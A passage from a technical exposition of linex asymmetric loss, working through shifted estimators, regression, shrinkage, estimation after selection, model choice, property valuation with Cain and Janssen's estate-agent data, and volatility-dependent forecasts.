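The error of this estimate is Δ = (X̄ − θ) − as²/2n. In normal samples X̄ and s² are independent, so the average of exp(aΔ) is the average of exp(a(X̄ − θ)) times the average of exp(−a²s²/2n). The average of exp(a(X̄ − θ)) is exp(τ/2), where τ = a²σ²/n. To find the other one, let ν be the degrees of freedom, here n − 1. The quantity W = νs²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, for which the average of exp(−tW) is (1 + 2t)^(−ν/2). Since a²s²/2n equals (τ/2ν)W, its contribution is (1 + τ/ν)^(−ν/2). The average of aΔ is −τ/2, because s² equals σ² on average. The risk is therefore

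b(exp(τ/2)(1 + τ/ν)^(−ν/2) + τ/2 − 1).

The sample mean has risk b(exp(τ/2) − 1). With ν = 2 the new estimate has the lower risk if

exp(τ/2)/(1 + τ/2) + τ/2 < exp(τ/2),

which simplifies to exp(τ/2) > 1 + τ/2. This holds for every positive τ. For larger ν the comparison is more favourable still. As ν grows, (1 + τ/ν)^(ν/2) rises towards exp(τ/2), so for a given τ the risk falls towards bτ/2, the value for a known variance. The estimate with s² in the shift therefore beats the sample mean at every θ and every σ² when ν is at least 2, that is, with three or more observations.

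With σ = 10, a = 0.5 and b = 1, the risks are as follows.

| Readings | Sample mean | Shift using s² | Shift using σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.5 | 15.7 | 4.17 |
| 6 | 7.03 | 2.85 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 2.49 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 0.649 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With 25 readings, the shift based on s² achieves 93 per cent of the reduction in risk that a known variance would allow. With three readings, it still cuts the risk to a quarter of what it would be without the shift, but that is nearly four times the risk achievable if σ² were known.

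Zellner states the improvement without any condition on the degrees of freedom, but it can fail when ν = 1. At τ = 0.5 the shifted estimate then has a risk of 0.298, against 0.284 for the sample mean, and its risk is higher for every τ below about 1.27. With one degree of freedom, s² varies so much that the noise added by the shift outweighs its benefit. A smaller shift fixes this. Hoque and colleagues attribute to Zellner a version that divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which halves the shift when there are two readings. At τ = 0.5 the risk is then 0.273, and this version has a lower risk than the sample mean for every τ and every sample size of two or more.

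The choice of estimate also affects how much data to collect. Takada and Nagao (2004), in *Asymptotic Improvement of the Sample Mean Vector for Sequential Point Estimation*, suppose that each observation costs c, in the same unit as the loss. With one mean, a positive a and a known variance, the risk plus the cost of sampling is ba²σ²/2n + cn, which is smallest at n = aσ√(b/2c). In the example, if each reading costs 0.02, the best number of readings is 25. When σ² is unknown, their rule recomputes s² after each observation and stops once n exceeds the value this formula gives with s² in place of σ². For small c, if the statistician reports the shifted mean, the rule costs about c/2 more than the ideal, or half the cost of one observation. Reporting the sample mean instead adds a²σ²c/4, which in the example is the cost of about six observations.

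### Regression coefficients and predictions

A least squares coefficient behaves like a sample mean with a different variance. In the simple regression y = β₀ + β₁x + error, with normal errors of variance σ², the estimated slope is normal with mean β₁ and variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of squared deviations of x from its average. The linex correction subtracts as²/(2Sxx), where s² comes from the residuals and has n − 2 degrees of freedom. The risk formula still holds with τ = a²σ²/Sxx and ν = n − 2, so the correction lowers the risk whenever there are at least four observations. Suppose 20 field plots show yields rising by 3.0 units per unit of fertilizer, with a standard error of 0.4. If a = 2, the shift is −2 × 0.16/2 = −0.16 and the estimate becomes 2.84.

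Zellner works out the case of predicting a new value of y. The variance in the shift is then

σ²(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx),

where x is the value of the predictor for the new case and x̄ is its average in the sample. The 1 represents the new observation's own noise, which no amount of past data can remove. As n grows, the shift for a coefficient vanishes, while the shift for a prediction approaches −aσ²/2.

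Separately shifted coefficients, like the shifted means of separate laboratories, do not combine into the right estimate of a sum or difference. Suppose two slopes have independent estimates, each with variance v, and the loss depends on their difference. Shifting each estimate by −av/2 leaves the difference uncorrected because the shifts cancel. The estimated difference has variance 2v, so the right shift is −av.

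### Using a guess about the slope

Researchers often have a guess at a coefficient from an earlier study. A pre-test estimator uses that guess unless a significance test rejects it, in which case it uses the least squares estimate. Hoque, Khan and Wesolowski (2009), in *Performance of Preliminary Test Estimator Under Linex Loss Function*, derive the exact linex risk of this procedure for the slope of a simple regression with unknown variance. They measure its efficiency as the risk of least squares divided by the risk of the pre-test estimator, so a value above 1 means the pre-test estimator has lower risk. For a = 3 and 20 observations, they find the following.

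| Significance level of the test | Highest efficiency | Lowest efficiency | True slope at the lowest efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.87 | 0.33 | 2.4 standard errors below the guess |
| 10% | 2.40 | 0.44 | 2.2 below |
| 20% | 1.58 | 0.61 | 1.95 below |
| 30% | 1.30 | 0.73 | 1.85 below |

The pre-test estimator does better when the guess is close to the truth. It does worst when the guess is about two standard errors too high, because the test then often fails to reject the guess and the researcher reports an overestimate, which the loss penalises more heavily than an underestimate when a is positive. When the guess is very far off, the test almost always rejects it and the two estimators coincide. Researchers can choose the significance level by setting the lowest efficiency they will accept. For an efficiency of at least 0.6 with 20 observations, they would test at the 20 per cent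 level.

In their 2017 paper, Hoque and colleagues add a shrinkage estimator, which moves the least squares slope a fixed number of estimated standard errors towards the guess. They find it the best of the three when the guess is nearly right. With a = 3, a standard error of 1 and 25 observations, its efficiency relative to least squares ranges from 0.37 to 2.74, with the lowest value occurring when the true slope is five standard errors below the guess.

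Both papers use unshifted least squares as the benchmark, which is a weak one under linex loss. In the 2017 setting, τ is 9 and least squares has a risk of 89.0. Subtracting as²/2 times the appropriate factor from the estimate, with 24 degrees of freedom, reduces the risk to 5.47. This is an efficiency of 16 at every true slope and requires no guess, so a researcher with strongly asymmetric losses should make the shift before considering pre-tests. Neither comparison covers whether a guess still helps after the shift.

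Under linex loss, shrinkage acts partly as a crude version of the shift. Shalabh, Toutenburg and Heumann (2006), in *Performance of Double k-class Estimators for Coefficients in Linear Regression Models*, study a family of estimators that pull all the regression coefficients towards zero. Using a large-sample approximation, they find that the usual members of this family do better than least squares if a has the same sign as the true value of the coefficient, or combination of coefficients, under study, and worse if the signs differ. Pulling a positive coefficient towards zero makes the estimate too low on average, which linex loss penalizes less than too high when a is positive. In their approximation, the benefit grows in proportion to the amount of shrinkage, without limit. This cannot hold in general, because an estimate that is far too low also incurs a large loss, so the result gives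 the direction of a small adjustment but not its best size.

### Several means at once

Suppose now that there are p unknown means, such as the incidence of a disease in p regions. The natural extension of the loss adds up the separate losses,

Σ bᵢ(exp(aᵢΔᵢ) − aᵢΔᵢ − 1),

with a separate asymmetry parameter and scale parameter for each mean. Shifting each sample mean by −aᵢσᵢ²/2n, where σᵢ² is the variance of an observation on the i-th quantity, minimizes each term among constant shifts. The correlations between the measurements do not affect these shifts, because each term involves only one error. Takada and Nagao credit Zellner with the result that the separate shifts beat the unadjusted sample means, both with known variances and with sample variances in their place.

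Determining whether one can improve on the separate shifts is harder. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, Stein considered independent normal observations with known variance under squared error loss. He proved that using each observation as the estimate of its own mean is admissible for one or two means and inadmissible for three or more. With three or more, pulling all the estimates slightly towards a common point lowers the total risk wherever the true means lie, even if the quantities are unrelated.

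The same improvement is possible under linex loss. Take independent sample means Xᵢ with variance 1, and the same a and b for all of them. Add to each shifted estimate a small correction gᵢ that depends smoothly on all the sample means. In the exponential term, the factor exp(a(Xᵢ − θᵢ) − a²/2) has the same effect as moving the distribution of Xᵢ up by a. The correction therefore changes the i-th risk by b times the average of

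exp(a·gᵢ⁺) − 1 − a·gᵢ,

where gᵢ⁺ is the value of gᵢ when Xᵢ is larger by a. If gᵢ is small and varies slowly, gᵢ⁺ is about gᵢ plus a times its slope in Xᵢ. The total change in risk is then approximately

ba² × the average of Σ(slope of gᵢ + gᵢ²/2).

This is ba²/2 times the change in risk that the same corrections produce under squared error loss when one adds them to the unshifted means. A correction that works there also works here, provided that the neglected terms are small enough. One choice is

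gᵢ = −(p − 2)Xᵢ/(K + ΣXⱼ²),

for which the sum inside the average is at most −(p − 2)²/2 divided by K + ΣXⱼ². The neglected terms are smaller than this by a factor of order 1/√K, so a large enough constant K makes the total change negative for every set of true means. The separate shifts are therefore inadmissible for three or more means. With two means the factor p − 2 is zero and the argument gives no improvement, while with one mean the shifted estimate is admissible.

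A large K guarantees an improvement but makes it tiny. The gain is worthwhile only if the true means are similar, and with a hierarchical prior, the data can be used to estimate how similar they are. In a three-stage model, the data depend on the means, the means depend on unknowns such as their centre and spread, and those unknowns have their own prior. Parsian takes this approach for a vector of normal means with known variances, derives a generalized Bayes estimate (one from an improper prior) under linex loss, and proves it admissible. An admissible estimate need not beat the separate shifts everywhere, and this one may offer no gain when the means are unrelated.

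The possible gain is easy to calculate when the centre and spread are known. If the true means vary around their centre with a variance equal to that of each sample mean, the Bayes estimate moves every sample mean halfway to the centre. The posterior variance is half the sampling variance, which halves both the linex shift and the expected loss. For ten means with τ = 1 and b = 1, the total expected loss falls from 5 to 2.5. A three-stage estimate uses a centre and spread estimated from the data, so it should achieve only part of this gain.

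### Estimating the better of two populations

Estimation is more complicated when the data also determine which mean to estimate. A doctor may try two treatments, choose the one with the better results and then want to know how effective it is. The chosen treatment's sample mean tends to be too high, because a treatment with lucky results is more likely to be chosen. Arshad, Abdalghani and Meena (2019), in *Estimation after selection from bivariate normal population using LINEX loss function*, study a version with two measurements. An easily obtained measurement X, such as a current test grade, decides which of two populations to select. The aim is to estimate the selected population's mean for a measurement Y that is harder to obtain, such as a later grade. The measurements are normal, and their variances and covariance are known and the same in both populations.

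They consider estimates of the form Y + d, where Y is the observation from the selected population and d is a constant. If X and Y have a positive covariance σxy, the constants that no other constant beats everywhere run from

−aσy²/2 − (1/a) log(2Φ(aσxy/(√2·σx)))

up to −aσy²/2. Here σx and σy are the standard deviations of X and Y, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is below z. The upper end is the ordinary linex shift, which is right when the two populations are so far apart that selection involves no luck. The lower end is best when their X means are equal and luck alone decides. With a negative covariance, selecting a high X tends to produce a low Y, so the extra correction is upwards. With no covariance, only the ordinary shift remains.

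If X and Y are the same measurement, with standard deviation 1, and a = b = 1, the range runs from −0.919 to −0.5. The risks at the two extremes are as follows.

| Constant added | Populations equal | Populations far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| −0.5 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
| −0.919 | 0.355 | 0.577 |

The shifts at both ends of the range beat the unshifted estimate in both columns. The larger shift does better than the smaller one by 0.10 when the populations are equal and worse by 0.08 when they are far apart, so it makes sense for someone who expects the populations to be close.

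Arshad and colleagues point out that the ordinary shift is also the Bayes estimate from a flat prior. A Bayesian with that prior does not adjust for selection, because the choice of population is determined by the data and adds no further information. A proper prior does shrink extreme results. With a normal prior for the means, the Bayes estimate moves a high Y towards the prior mean by an amount that depends on the prior and not on the number of populations.

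### Choosing between statistical models

A simple model usually gives estimates with less variance than a complicated one, but more bias. The normal risk calculation turns this trade-off into a rule for choosing between them. If an estimator's error is normal with mean B and variance V, its linex risk with b = 1 is

exp(aB + a²V/2) − aB − 1.

A focused information criterion selects a model for estimating one chosen quantity, called the focus. It estimates the risk of each candidate model's estimate of the focus and selects the model with the lowest value. In *Focused Information Criteria*, Claeskens and Hjort illustrate the usual squared error version with data on 691 people who had type 1 diabetes. Five optional risk factors for eye disease give 32 possible models, and the criterion selects different models for different groups of patients. For linex loss, they start from a theorem that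 the error of each model's estimate is approximately normal in large samples when the models are not too far from the truth, and they work out the bias and variance of that error. Inserting these into the formula above gives a linex criterion.

Under linex loss, the choice between models can depend on the sign of the bias, which never matters under squared error loss. Suppose that a small model has a variance of 1 and a bias of either +1 or −1, and that a large model has a variance of 2.2 and no bias. Under squared error loss, the small model has the lower risk in both cases, 2 compared with 2.2. Under linex loss with a = 1, the large model's risk is 2.00, while the small model's is 2.48 if its bias is +1 and 0.61 if it is −1.

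These figures are for unshifted estimates. If the analyst first shifts each model's estimate by −aV/2, the bias B acts like a wrong shift of the sample mean, and the risk becomes

(exp(aB) − aB − 1) + a²V/2.

The large model now scores 1.10, and the small one scores 1.22 or 0.87. The ranking in this example stays the same, but the differences are much smaller because the shift removes most of the penalty that linex loss puts on variance.

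In practice the bias is the hard part to estimate. In Claeskens and Hjort's setting, the uncertainty in the bias does not become small relative to the standard error, even in a very large sample. Under squared error loss, the square of an estimated bias is too large on average by the variance of that estimate, so they subtract this variance and set any negative result to zero. Linex loss has a similar problem. If the estimated bias is normal with the right mean and variance κ, the exponential term is too large on average by a factor of exp(a²κ/2). In the example, an analyst who estimates the small model's bias by comparing its answer with the large model's would typically have κ = 2.2 − 1 = 1.2. With a = 1 the factor is 1.82, which is enough to make the analyst reject a good small model unless they correct for it.

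## Valuing houses for tax and for sale

Varian devised linex for *A Bayesian approach to real estate assessment* (1975), a chapter on valuing property for tax in a volume honouring the statistician Leonard J. Savage. Twenty years later Cain and Janssen applied it to private sales and asked an estate agent what errors of different sizes would cost. For a typical house in their data, linex changes the valuation by less than 1 per cent.

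### What an assessor loses

When an assessor undervalues a house, the government loses the tax rate times the error. At a rate of 2 per cent, an undervaluation of $10,000 loses $200 a year and one of $40,000 loses $800. This loss grows in proportion to the error, as on the linear branch of linex. A small overvaluation may cost the assessor nothing, because the owner pays the bill without noticing. As the error grows, the owner becomes more likely to appeal, and the refund at stake also grows. The expected cost is roughly the probability of an appeal times the refund, so it rises faster than a straight line, as an exponential does. Cain and Janssen remark that the consequences of errors are more clearly defined in Varian's tax application than in their own.

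The match is only rough, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. The tax rate is 2 per cent and a is 1 per $10,000. Far from zero, the linear branch has slope ab, which equals the tax rate if b is $200.

| Size of error | Tax lost if too low | Linex loss if too low | Linex loss if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $200 | $74 | $144 |
| $40,000 | $800 | $604 | $9,920 |
| $60,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $79,300 |

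For undervaluations, the linex loss is nearly flat at first and then runs parallel to the lost tax, about $200 below it. For overvaluations, it soon becomes unrealistically high. It reaches $79,300 for a $60,000 error on one house, more than any dispute over that error should cost. Once an owner is certain to appeal, a further dollar of overvaluation adds little beyond a larger refund. The exponential branch is therefore reasonable only while a larger error still makes an appeal more likely.

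The cost of an overvaluation also depends on who owns the house. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of accuracy and fairness in property tax assessment, reports that owners of expensive homes file a disproportionate share of appeals because they have larger tax bills at stake and more resources to appeal. Appeals therefore mainly correct overvaluations of expensive homes. *Fairness Drift* (2026) finds the same pattern in Cook County, Illinois, where both appeals and the reductions owners win rise steeply with property value. Linex with a single a assigns the same loss to a $20,000 overvaluation of a cottage and of a mansion. An assessor could use a larger a for expensive houses, but that would count only the assessor's own costs and ignore the owner of an overvalued cottage who never appeals and keeps paying too much tax.

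### Adjusting a regression valuation

An assessor's regression predicts the price of a house from features such as its age and floor area. With normal errors of known variance and a flat prior, the linex valuation is the least squares prediction minus av/2, where v is the predictive variance. Zellner traces this adjustment to Varian's chapter, as do Cain and Janssen.

Because v is larger for houses unlike those in the sample, two houses with the same predicted price can receive different valuations, and the more unusual house gets the larger reduction.

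Applying linex to errors in dollars can make a tax system less fair. Suppose that prediction errors are proportional to price, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and a is 0.00001 per dollar. A house with a predicted price of $200,000 then has a standard deviation of $20,000 and gets a reduction of $2,000, or 1 per cent. A house with a predicted price of $800,000 has a standard deviation of $80,000 and gets a reduction of $32,000, or 4 per cent. The more expensive house therefore gets a lower valuation relative to its price. Weber and McMillen (2006) describe a well-documented tendency for lower-priced properties to receive higher assessments relative to price. They argue that assessors' desire to avoid appeals, together with a lack of market information, may make assessments less uniform. In this example, an assessor can avoid the effect by applying linex to errors in the logarithm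 of the price, which reduces both valuations by the same percentage.

### An estate agent and 133 sales

Cain and Janssen consider an agent hired to value a house before a sale. The owner may sell too cheaply if the valuation is too low, while a valuation that is too high may deter buyers, so that the house sells late or not at all. A serious error could also lead to a claim for compensation or professional negligence, so the agent's loss may exceed the error.

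Cain and Janssen's data cover 133 single-storey family homes that sold through a multiple listing system within a year. Prices ranged from $74,000 to $172,000 and averaged $109,954. The listings gave about forty characteristics of each house, and Cain and Janssen chose a subset of these with the help of a local real estate company. Their regression uses nine explanatory variables. One is the month of sale, which they included because prices were rising during the year.

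They also needed a prior, which they got from long discussions with a real estate agent. The agent gave an average and a range for each coefficient, and they took a quarter of the range as the standard deviation. The agent's beliefs were close to the least squares estimates.

| Feature | Agent's prior mean (standard deviation) | Least squares estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Each year of age | −$1,000 (300) | −$960 (227) |
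| Each square metre of floor | $500 (50) | $473 (55) |
| Each garage space | $5,000 (1,000) | $4,923 (1,307) |
| Attached garage | $5,000 (1,000) | $5,282 (1,934) |
| Each level of basement development | $3,000 (500) | $4,338 (1,157) |
| Each wood-burning fireplace | $3,000 (500) | $2,690 (1,093) |
| Each month later in the year | $500 (200) | $859 (213) |
| Exclusive Aspen neighbourhood | $10,000 (1,500) | $11,985 (3,406) |
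| Each minute's drive from the centre | −$1,000 (250) | −$936 (392) |

The regression explains 74 per cent of the variation in prices, and its average absolute error is $6,356, or just under 6 per cent. The residuals are close to normal, which supports using the normal formula. The agent was slightly too confident about how well these features predict prices. The standard deviation of the errors is about $7,100 in the prior and $8,498 in the regression.

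The correlations between coefficients were much harder to elicit. The agent could not think about covariances directly, so Cain and Janssen worked from small tables of joint probabilities, such as the chance that two coefficients are both above their averages. They call the process demanding and subject to imprecision, and three of the resulting correlations are incompatible. The floor area coefficient has a correlation of −0.6 with the intercept and −0.8 with the age coefficient, so the correlation between the intercept and the age coefficient cannot be negative, but they report −0.2. The prior is therefore not a valid probability distribution. This probably matters little for the linex adjustment, which is similar when they use a flat prior instead.

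### Three curves from the same answers

The expected loss from a bad valuation depends on how likely the owner is to seek damages, how much a court would award and what the lawyers would charge. Cain and Janssen described a series of assumed cases to the agent, who gave a typical expected loss for each. They then fitted three loss functions to these points by least squares:

- Lin-lin loss, with $1.465 for each dollar of overestimation and $0.993 for each dollar of underestimation, a ratio of 1.475.
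- Asymmetric quadratic loss, which multiplies the squared error by 0.0000696 for overestimates and by 0.0000483 for underestimates, a ratio of 1.441.
- Linex loss, with a = 0.0000212 per dollar and b = 258,500.

The fitted curves give the following losses, rounded to the nearest $100. Each cell lists the loss from an overestimate first, then the loss from an underestimate.

| Size of error | Lin-lin | Asymmetric quadratic | Linex |
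|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $7,300 / $5,000 | $1,700 / $1,200 | $1,500 / $1,400 |
| $10,000 | $14,700 / $9,900 | $7,000 / $4,800 | $6,200 / $5,400 |
| $20,000 | $29,300 / $19,900 | $27,800 / $19,300 | $26,900 / $20,300 |
| $30,000 | $44,000 / $29,800 | $62,600 / $43,500 | $65,400 / $42,800 |

The three curves nearly agree for an error of $20,000 and differ widely elsewhere. For an overestimate of $5,000, the lin-lin loss is almost five times the linex loss. Cain and Janssen do not list the agent's answers, but the curves' agreement near $20,000 suggests that many of the assumed cases involved errors of about that size. The regression's errors are usually much smaller.

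The fitted b has to be large because a is so small, and it exceeds the price of every house in the sample. For small errors, the linex loss is approximately the squared error multiplied by ba²/2, which is 0.0000581 here and lies between the two coefficients of the asymmetric quadratic loss. The product aΔ reaches 1 only when the error is about $47,000, more than five times the standard deviation of the prediction for a typical house. Nearly all realistic errors are therefore small enough that linex resembles squared error, and the exponential and linear branches have little influence on the valuation.

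### The adjustments

Cain and Janssen value two houses. One is close to the sample average: 20 years old, 115 square metres, with two garage spaces, a finished basement and one fireplace. With the agent's prior, its predicted price has a mean of $111,195 and a variance of 69,784,032, which corresponds to a standard deviation of $8,354. The linex shift is

−0.0000212 × 69,784,032 / 2 ≈ −$740,

so the agent should value the house at $110,455. The other house is less typical: ten years old and 100 square metres, with no garage, no fireplace and an undeveloped basement. The adjustments for both are as follows.

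| House and prior | Predictive mean | Standard deviation | Lin-lin | Asymmetric quadratic | Linex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, agent's prior | $111,195 | $8,354 | −$2,030 | −$1,211 | −$740 |
| Typical, flat prior | $110,074 | $8,662 | −$2,105 | −$1,256 | −$795 |
| Unusual, agent's prior | $86,876 | $8,732 | −$2,122 | −$1,266 | −$808 |
| Unusual, flat prior | $83,829 | $9,815 | −$2,385 | −$1,423 | −$1,021 |

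For the unusual house, replacing the agent's prior with a flat one raises the linex adjustment by 26 per cent but the lin-lin adjustment by only 12 per cent. This is because the linex adjustment depends on the variance and the lin-lin adjustment on the standard deviation. The same change lowers the predictive mean by $3,047, about three times the larger of the two linex adjustments. For the typical house, it changes the mean by $1,121, which is also more than the linex adjustment. An agent with limited time would therefore gain more from improving the prediction than from refining the loss function.

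Under both priors, the exact predictive distribution is a Student t, which makes the expected linex loss infinite. Cain and Janssen treat the distribution as normal because it has more than 120 degrees of freedom. This approximation is harmless here because the infinite loss comes entirely from impossible prices, millions of dollars below zero.

### What ignoring the asymmetry costs

For the typical house with the agent's prior, the scaled variance is

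τ = 0.0000212² × 69,784,032 ≈ 0.031.

An agent who reports the predictive mean has an expected loss of about $4,086, compared with about $4,054 for the adjusted valuation. Ignoring the asymmetry therefore adds about $32 per valuation to the expected loss. This is an increase of about τ/4, or 0.8 per cent, which Cain and Janssen round to 1 per cent. They put the increase at about 3 per cent for lin-lin loss and 2 per cent for asymmetric quadratic loss, or roughly $240 and $90.

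Adjusting for the wrong loss function can be worse than not adjusting. If the linex curve is right and the agent subtracts the lin-lin adjustment of $2,030, the valuation is $1,290 too low. The expected loss is then $96 above the minimum, three times the excess from making no adjustment. If the lin-lin curve is right, the linex adjustment of $740 still achieves about 60 per cent of the possible saving. An agent who cannot decide between the two curves therefore has some reason to prefer the smaller adjustment.

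Ignoring the asymmetry adds little to the expected loss here because the predictions are accurate and a is small. If the standard deviation were $50,000, as it might be for expensive or unusual houses, the same a would give a τ of 1.12 and an adjustment of $26,500. Reporting the mean would then raise the expected loss by 34 per cent. Developers of automated valuation models also have to choose a loss function. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (2026) notes that these models usually minimize squared error, although over- and undervaluation often have different costs in mortgage lending and taxation. It cites a 2022 comparison in which Hjort and colleagues trained the same type of model with different loss functions and found that the choice affected both its accuracy and the distribution of its errors.

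### Why the linex adjustment seemed small

Cain and Janssen showed the results to the agent, who found all the adjustments plausible but thought the quadratic and linex ones "somewhat small in percentage terms". For the typical house with the agent's prior, the linex adjustment is 0.7 per cent of the predicted price, compared with 1.1 per cent for the asymmetric quadratic and 1.8 per cent for lin-lin.

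All three adjustments come from the same answers, so they differ because the loss curves have different shapes. Under the fitted lin-lin loss, the loss from an overestimate is 1.475 times the loss from an underestimate of the same size, whether the error is $500 or $50,000. Under linex, the ratio depends on the size of the error. With the fitted a, it is 1.07 at $5,000 and 1.15 at $10,000, and it reaches 1.475 only at about $27,500, which is more than three standard deviations. No linex curve could represent a belief that overestimates of every size are about one and a half times as bad as underestimates. The fitted linex curve is nearly symmetric for the errors that usually occur, so it gives a small adjustment.

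The error sizes used in the interview therefore matter as much as the agent's answers. Suppose Cain and Janssen had asked about only one error size, and the agent had said that an overestimate of that size costs 1.475 times as much as an underestimate. The linex curve with that ratio would give the typical house one of the following adjustments, depending on the size they had asked about.

| Size of error in the question | Implied a, per dollar | Adjustment |
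|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.0000582 | −$2,030 |
| $20,000 | 0.0000291 | −$1,020 |
| $30,000 | 0.0000194 | −$680 |

The same opinion about costs leads to an adjustment three times as large when the question is about a $10,000 error instead of a $30,000 one. At $10,000, the linex adjustment happens to equal the lin-lin adjustment, which the agent did not call small.

Fitting the curve by least squares makes the problem worse. An overestimate of $30,000 has a linex loss of about $65,000, so a curve that is wrong by 10 per cent there misses by $6,500. For an overestimate of $5,000, a 10 per cent miss is only $150. Because the method squares these misses, a depends mostly on the largest assumed errors, even though an error of $30,000 or more in either direction should occur only about once in 3,000 valuations of the typical house. Minimizing percentage discrepancies, or giving more weight to likely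 errors, would better reflect the agent's views about ordinary mistakes.

The agent's reaction does not prove that $740 is too small, because the adjustment saves only $32 and people have little practice in judging whether a price should be 0.7 or 1.8 per cent below its expected value. But the reaction gives Cain and Janssen a reason to ask the agent more specifically whether overvaluing this house by $8,000, about one standard deviation, would cost only 12 per cent more than undervaluing it by the same amount, as the fitted linex curve implies. If the agent put the difference nearer 50 per cent, a would have to be more than three times as large.

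## Forecasting when volatility changes

Cain and Janssen assumed that the unexplained part of house prices had the same variance all year. Share prices and exchange rates, by contrast, have long calm spells and long turbulent ones. The linex shift is proportional to the variance, so forecasts of these series need a larger shift in turbulent periods. Christoffersen and Diebold proved this in 1997 and calculated the added loss from keeping the shift constant.

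### A bias that moves with the variance

Let m and v be the mean and variance of next period's outcome, given everything the forecaster knows today. These are the conditional mean and conditional variance. If the outcome is normal given that information, the best linex forecast, in Zellner's sign convention, is

m − av/2.

Christoffersen and Diebold's first theorem covers any loss that depends only on the error. If the outcome is m + x, where x is normal with mean zero and variance v, and the forecast is m + c, then the error is c − x, which does not involve m. The best c can therefore depend only on the loss function and v.

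The usual model of changing variance is GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. In its simplest form, the next period's variance is a constant plus multiples of the latest squared error and the latest variance, so a large error in either direction raises the variance for some time.

Suppose the constant is 0.25 and the multiples are 0.1 and 0.8, which gives a long-run average variance of 2.5. With a = 1 and a current variance of 2.5, the forecast is 1.25 below the mean. A surprise of 5 then raises the variance to 0.25 + 0.1 × 5² + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4.75, and the next forecast is 2.375 below the mean. The forecast shifts by the same amount whether the surprise was a rise or a fall. In a 1994 version of their paper, Christoffersen and Diebold point out that a GARCH series can be worth forecasting under asymmetric loss even when it is white noise, meaning that its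 past values do not help to predict its mean. The bias of a good forecast then varies over time, which complicates tests of whether forecasters are rational.

In a GARCH model, the formula is exact only one period ahead. Two periods ahead, the variance depends on a future surprise, so the error is a mixture of normals with different variances. In the example, starting from a variance of 2.5, the exact shift is −1.27 instead of −1.25. Three periods ahead, the expected loss is infinite for every forecast, as it is with a Student t distribution. A simulation would almost never reveal this, because the expected loss is infinite only due to cases where the first surprise exceeds about 5.6 standard deviations, which are very rare.

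### What the moving shift saves

In this example, a = 1 and b = 1, and the error variance v is 1 in half of all periods and 4 in the other half. The forecaster always knows which kind of period comes next. A forecast with shift c has an expected loss of exp(c + v/2) − c − 1, which gives the following figures.

| Shift | Loss when variance is 1 | Loss when variance is 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
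| None | 0.65 | 6.39 | 3.52 |
| Always −1.25 | 0.72 | 2.37 | 1.54 |
| Always −1.51 | 0.87 | 2.14 | 1.51 |
| −0.5 or −2, to match the variance | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The constant shift of −1.25 is minus half the average variance. Christoffersen and Diebold call a forecast with this kind of constant shift "pseudo-optimal". It gives 87 per cent of the reduction in loss that the moving shift gives. Replacing the constant shift with the moving one lowers the remaining loss by 19 per cent.

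Half the average variance is not quite the best constant. Averaged over both kinds of period, the expected loss is exp(c) × (exp(0.5) + exp(2))/2 − c − 1, which is smallest at

c = −log((exp(0.5) + exp(2))/2) = −1.51.

Half the average variance would be the best constant shift if the errors were normal with variance 2.5 in every period. The mixture has the same variance but more very large errors, which the exponential side of the loss penalizes heavily. The best constant is therefore closer to the shift that suits turbulent periods than half the average variance is.

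In calm periods the constant shift of −1.25 gives a higher expected loss than no shift, 0.72 against 0.65. Christoffersen and Diebold show that this always happens when the variance is low enough. In the example the threshold is 1.12, a little under half the average variance. A forecaster who adopts a constant shift during a long calm spell may see losses rise and wrongly conclude that the correction was a mistake.

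The moving shift also requires a good forecast of the variance. Suppose the forecaster misjudges the coming period's volatility in a fraction p of cases, equally often in each direction, and so applies the wrong shift. Each misjudgement adds 1.35 to the loss on average. The moving shift beats the best constant shift by only 0.26, so it loses its advantage once p exceeds about 19 per cent. A forecaster who cannot predict volatility well should use less extreme shifts.

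### Forecasts that are not normal

When the conditional distribution is not normal, the best shift depends on its whole shape. The best forecast under linex loss is still −(1/a) log E[exp(−ay)], where y is the outcome and the expectation uses today's information. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022), which considers forecasts of how high a flood will crest, gives the mean-and-variance formula as an approximation for small variances.

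The normal approximation can make flood forecasts dangerously low. Suppose the crest's height above the river bank has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 metre, and so a variance of 1 square metre. Underestimates do more harm than overestimates, so a is negative, here −0.5 per metre. The normal formula gives a forecast of 1.25 metres, but the exact answer is 1.39 metres because the distribution has a long upper tail, which the variance alone doesn't capture.

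When the expectation of exp(−ay) has no closed form, *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) estimates it by averaging exp(−ay) over simulated outcomes. For a normal outcome, 10,000 independent draws give this average a relative standard error of 1.3 per cent when the scaled variance τ is 1. When τ is 9, it is 90 per cent, because the few lowest draws make up most of the average.

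### Fitting a regression by linex loss

So far the forecaster has fitted a model in the usual way and then shifted its forecasts. The alternative is to choose the model's coefficients by minimizing linex loss on past data. Granger argued for this kind of approach in 1969, reasoning that a forecaster should estimate a model with the same criterion used to evaluate its forecasts.

In a linear regression, write Δᵢ for the fitted value minus the outcome in observation i, and xᵢ for a predictor. Least squares chooses coefficients for which ΣΔᵢxᵢ = 0. Differentiating the linex loss gives instead

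Σ(exp(aΔᵢ) − 1)xᵢ = 0,

with one such equation for each predictor. The intercept acts as a predictor that always equals 1, so its equation makes the average of exp(aΔᵢ) equal to 1. This is the sample version of linex unbiasedness.

If the errors are independent of the predictors, the two methods differ only in the intercept, apart from sampling noise. To see this, let y = α + βx + u, where u is independent of x. The best linex forecast for a given x is

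−(1/a) log E[exp(−ay)] = α + βx − (1/a) log E[exp(−au)].

The last term is the same for every x, so the line with the original slope and a shifted intercept is the best forecast everywhere. This holds whether or not the errors are normal.

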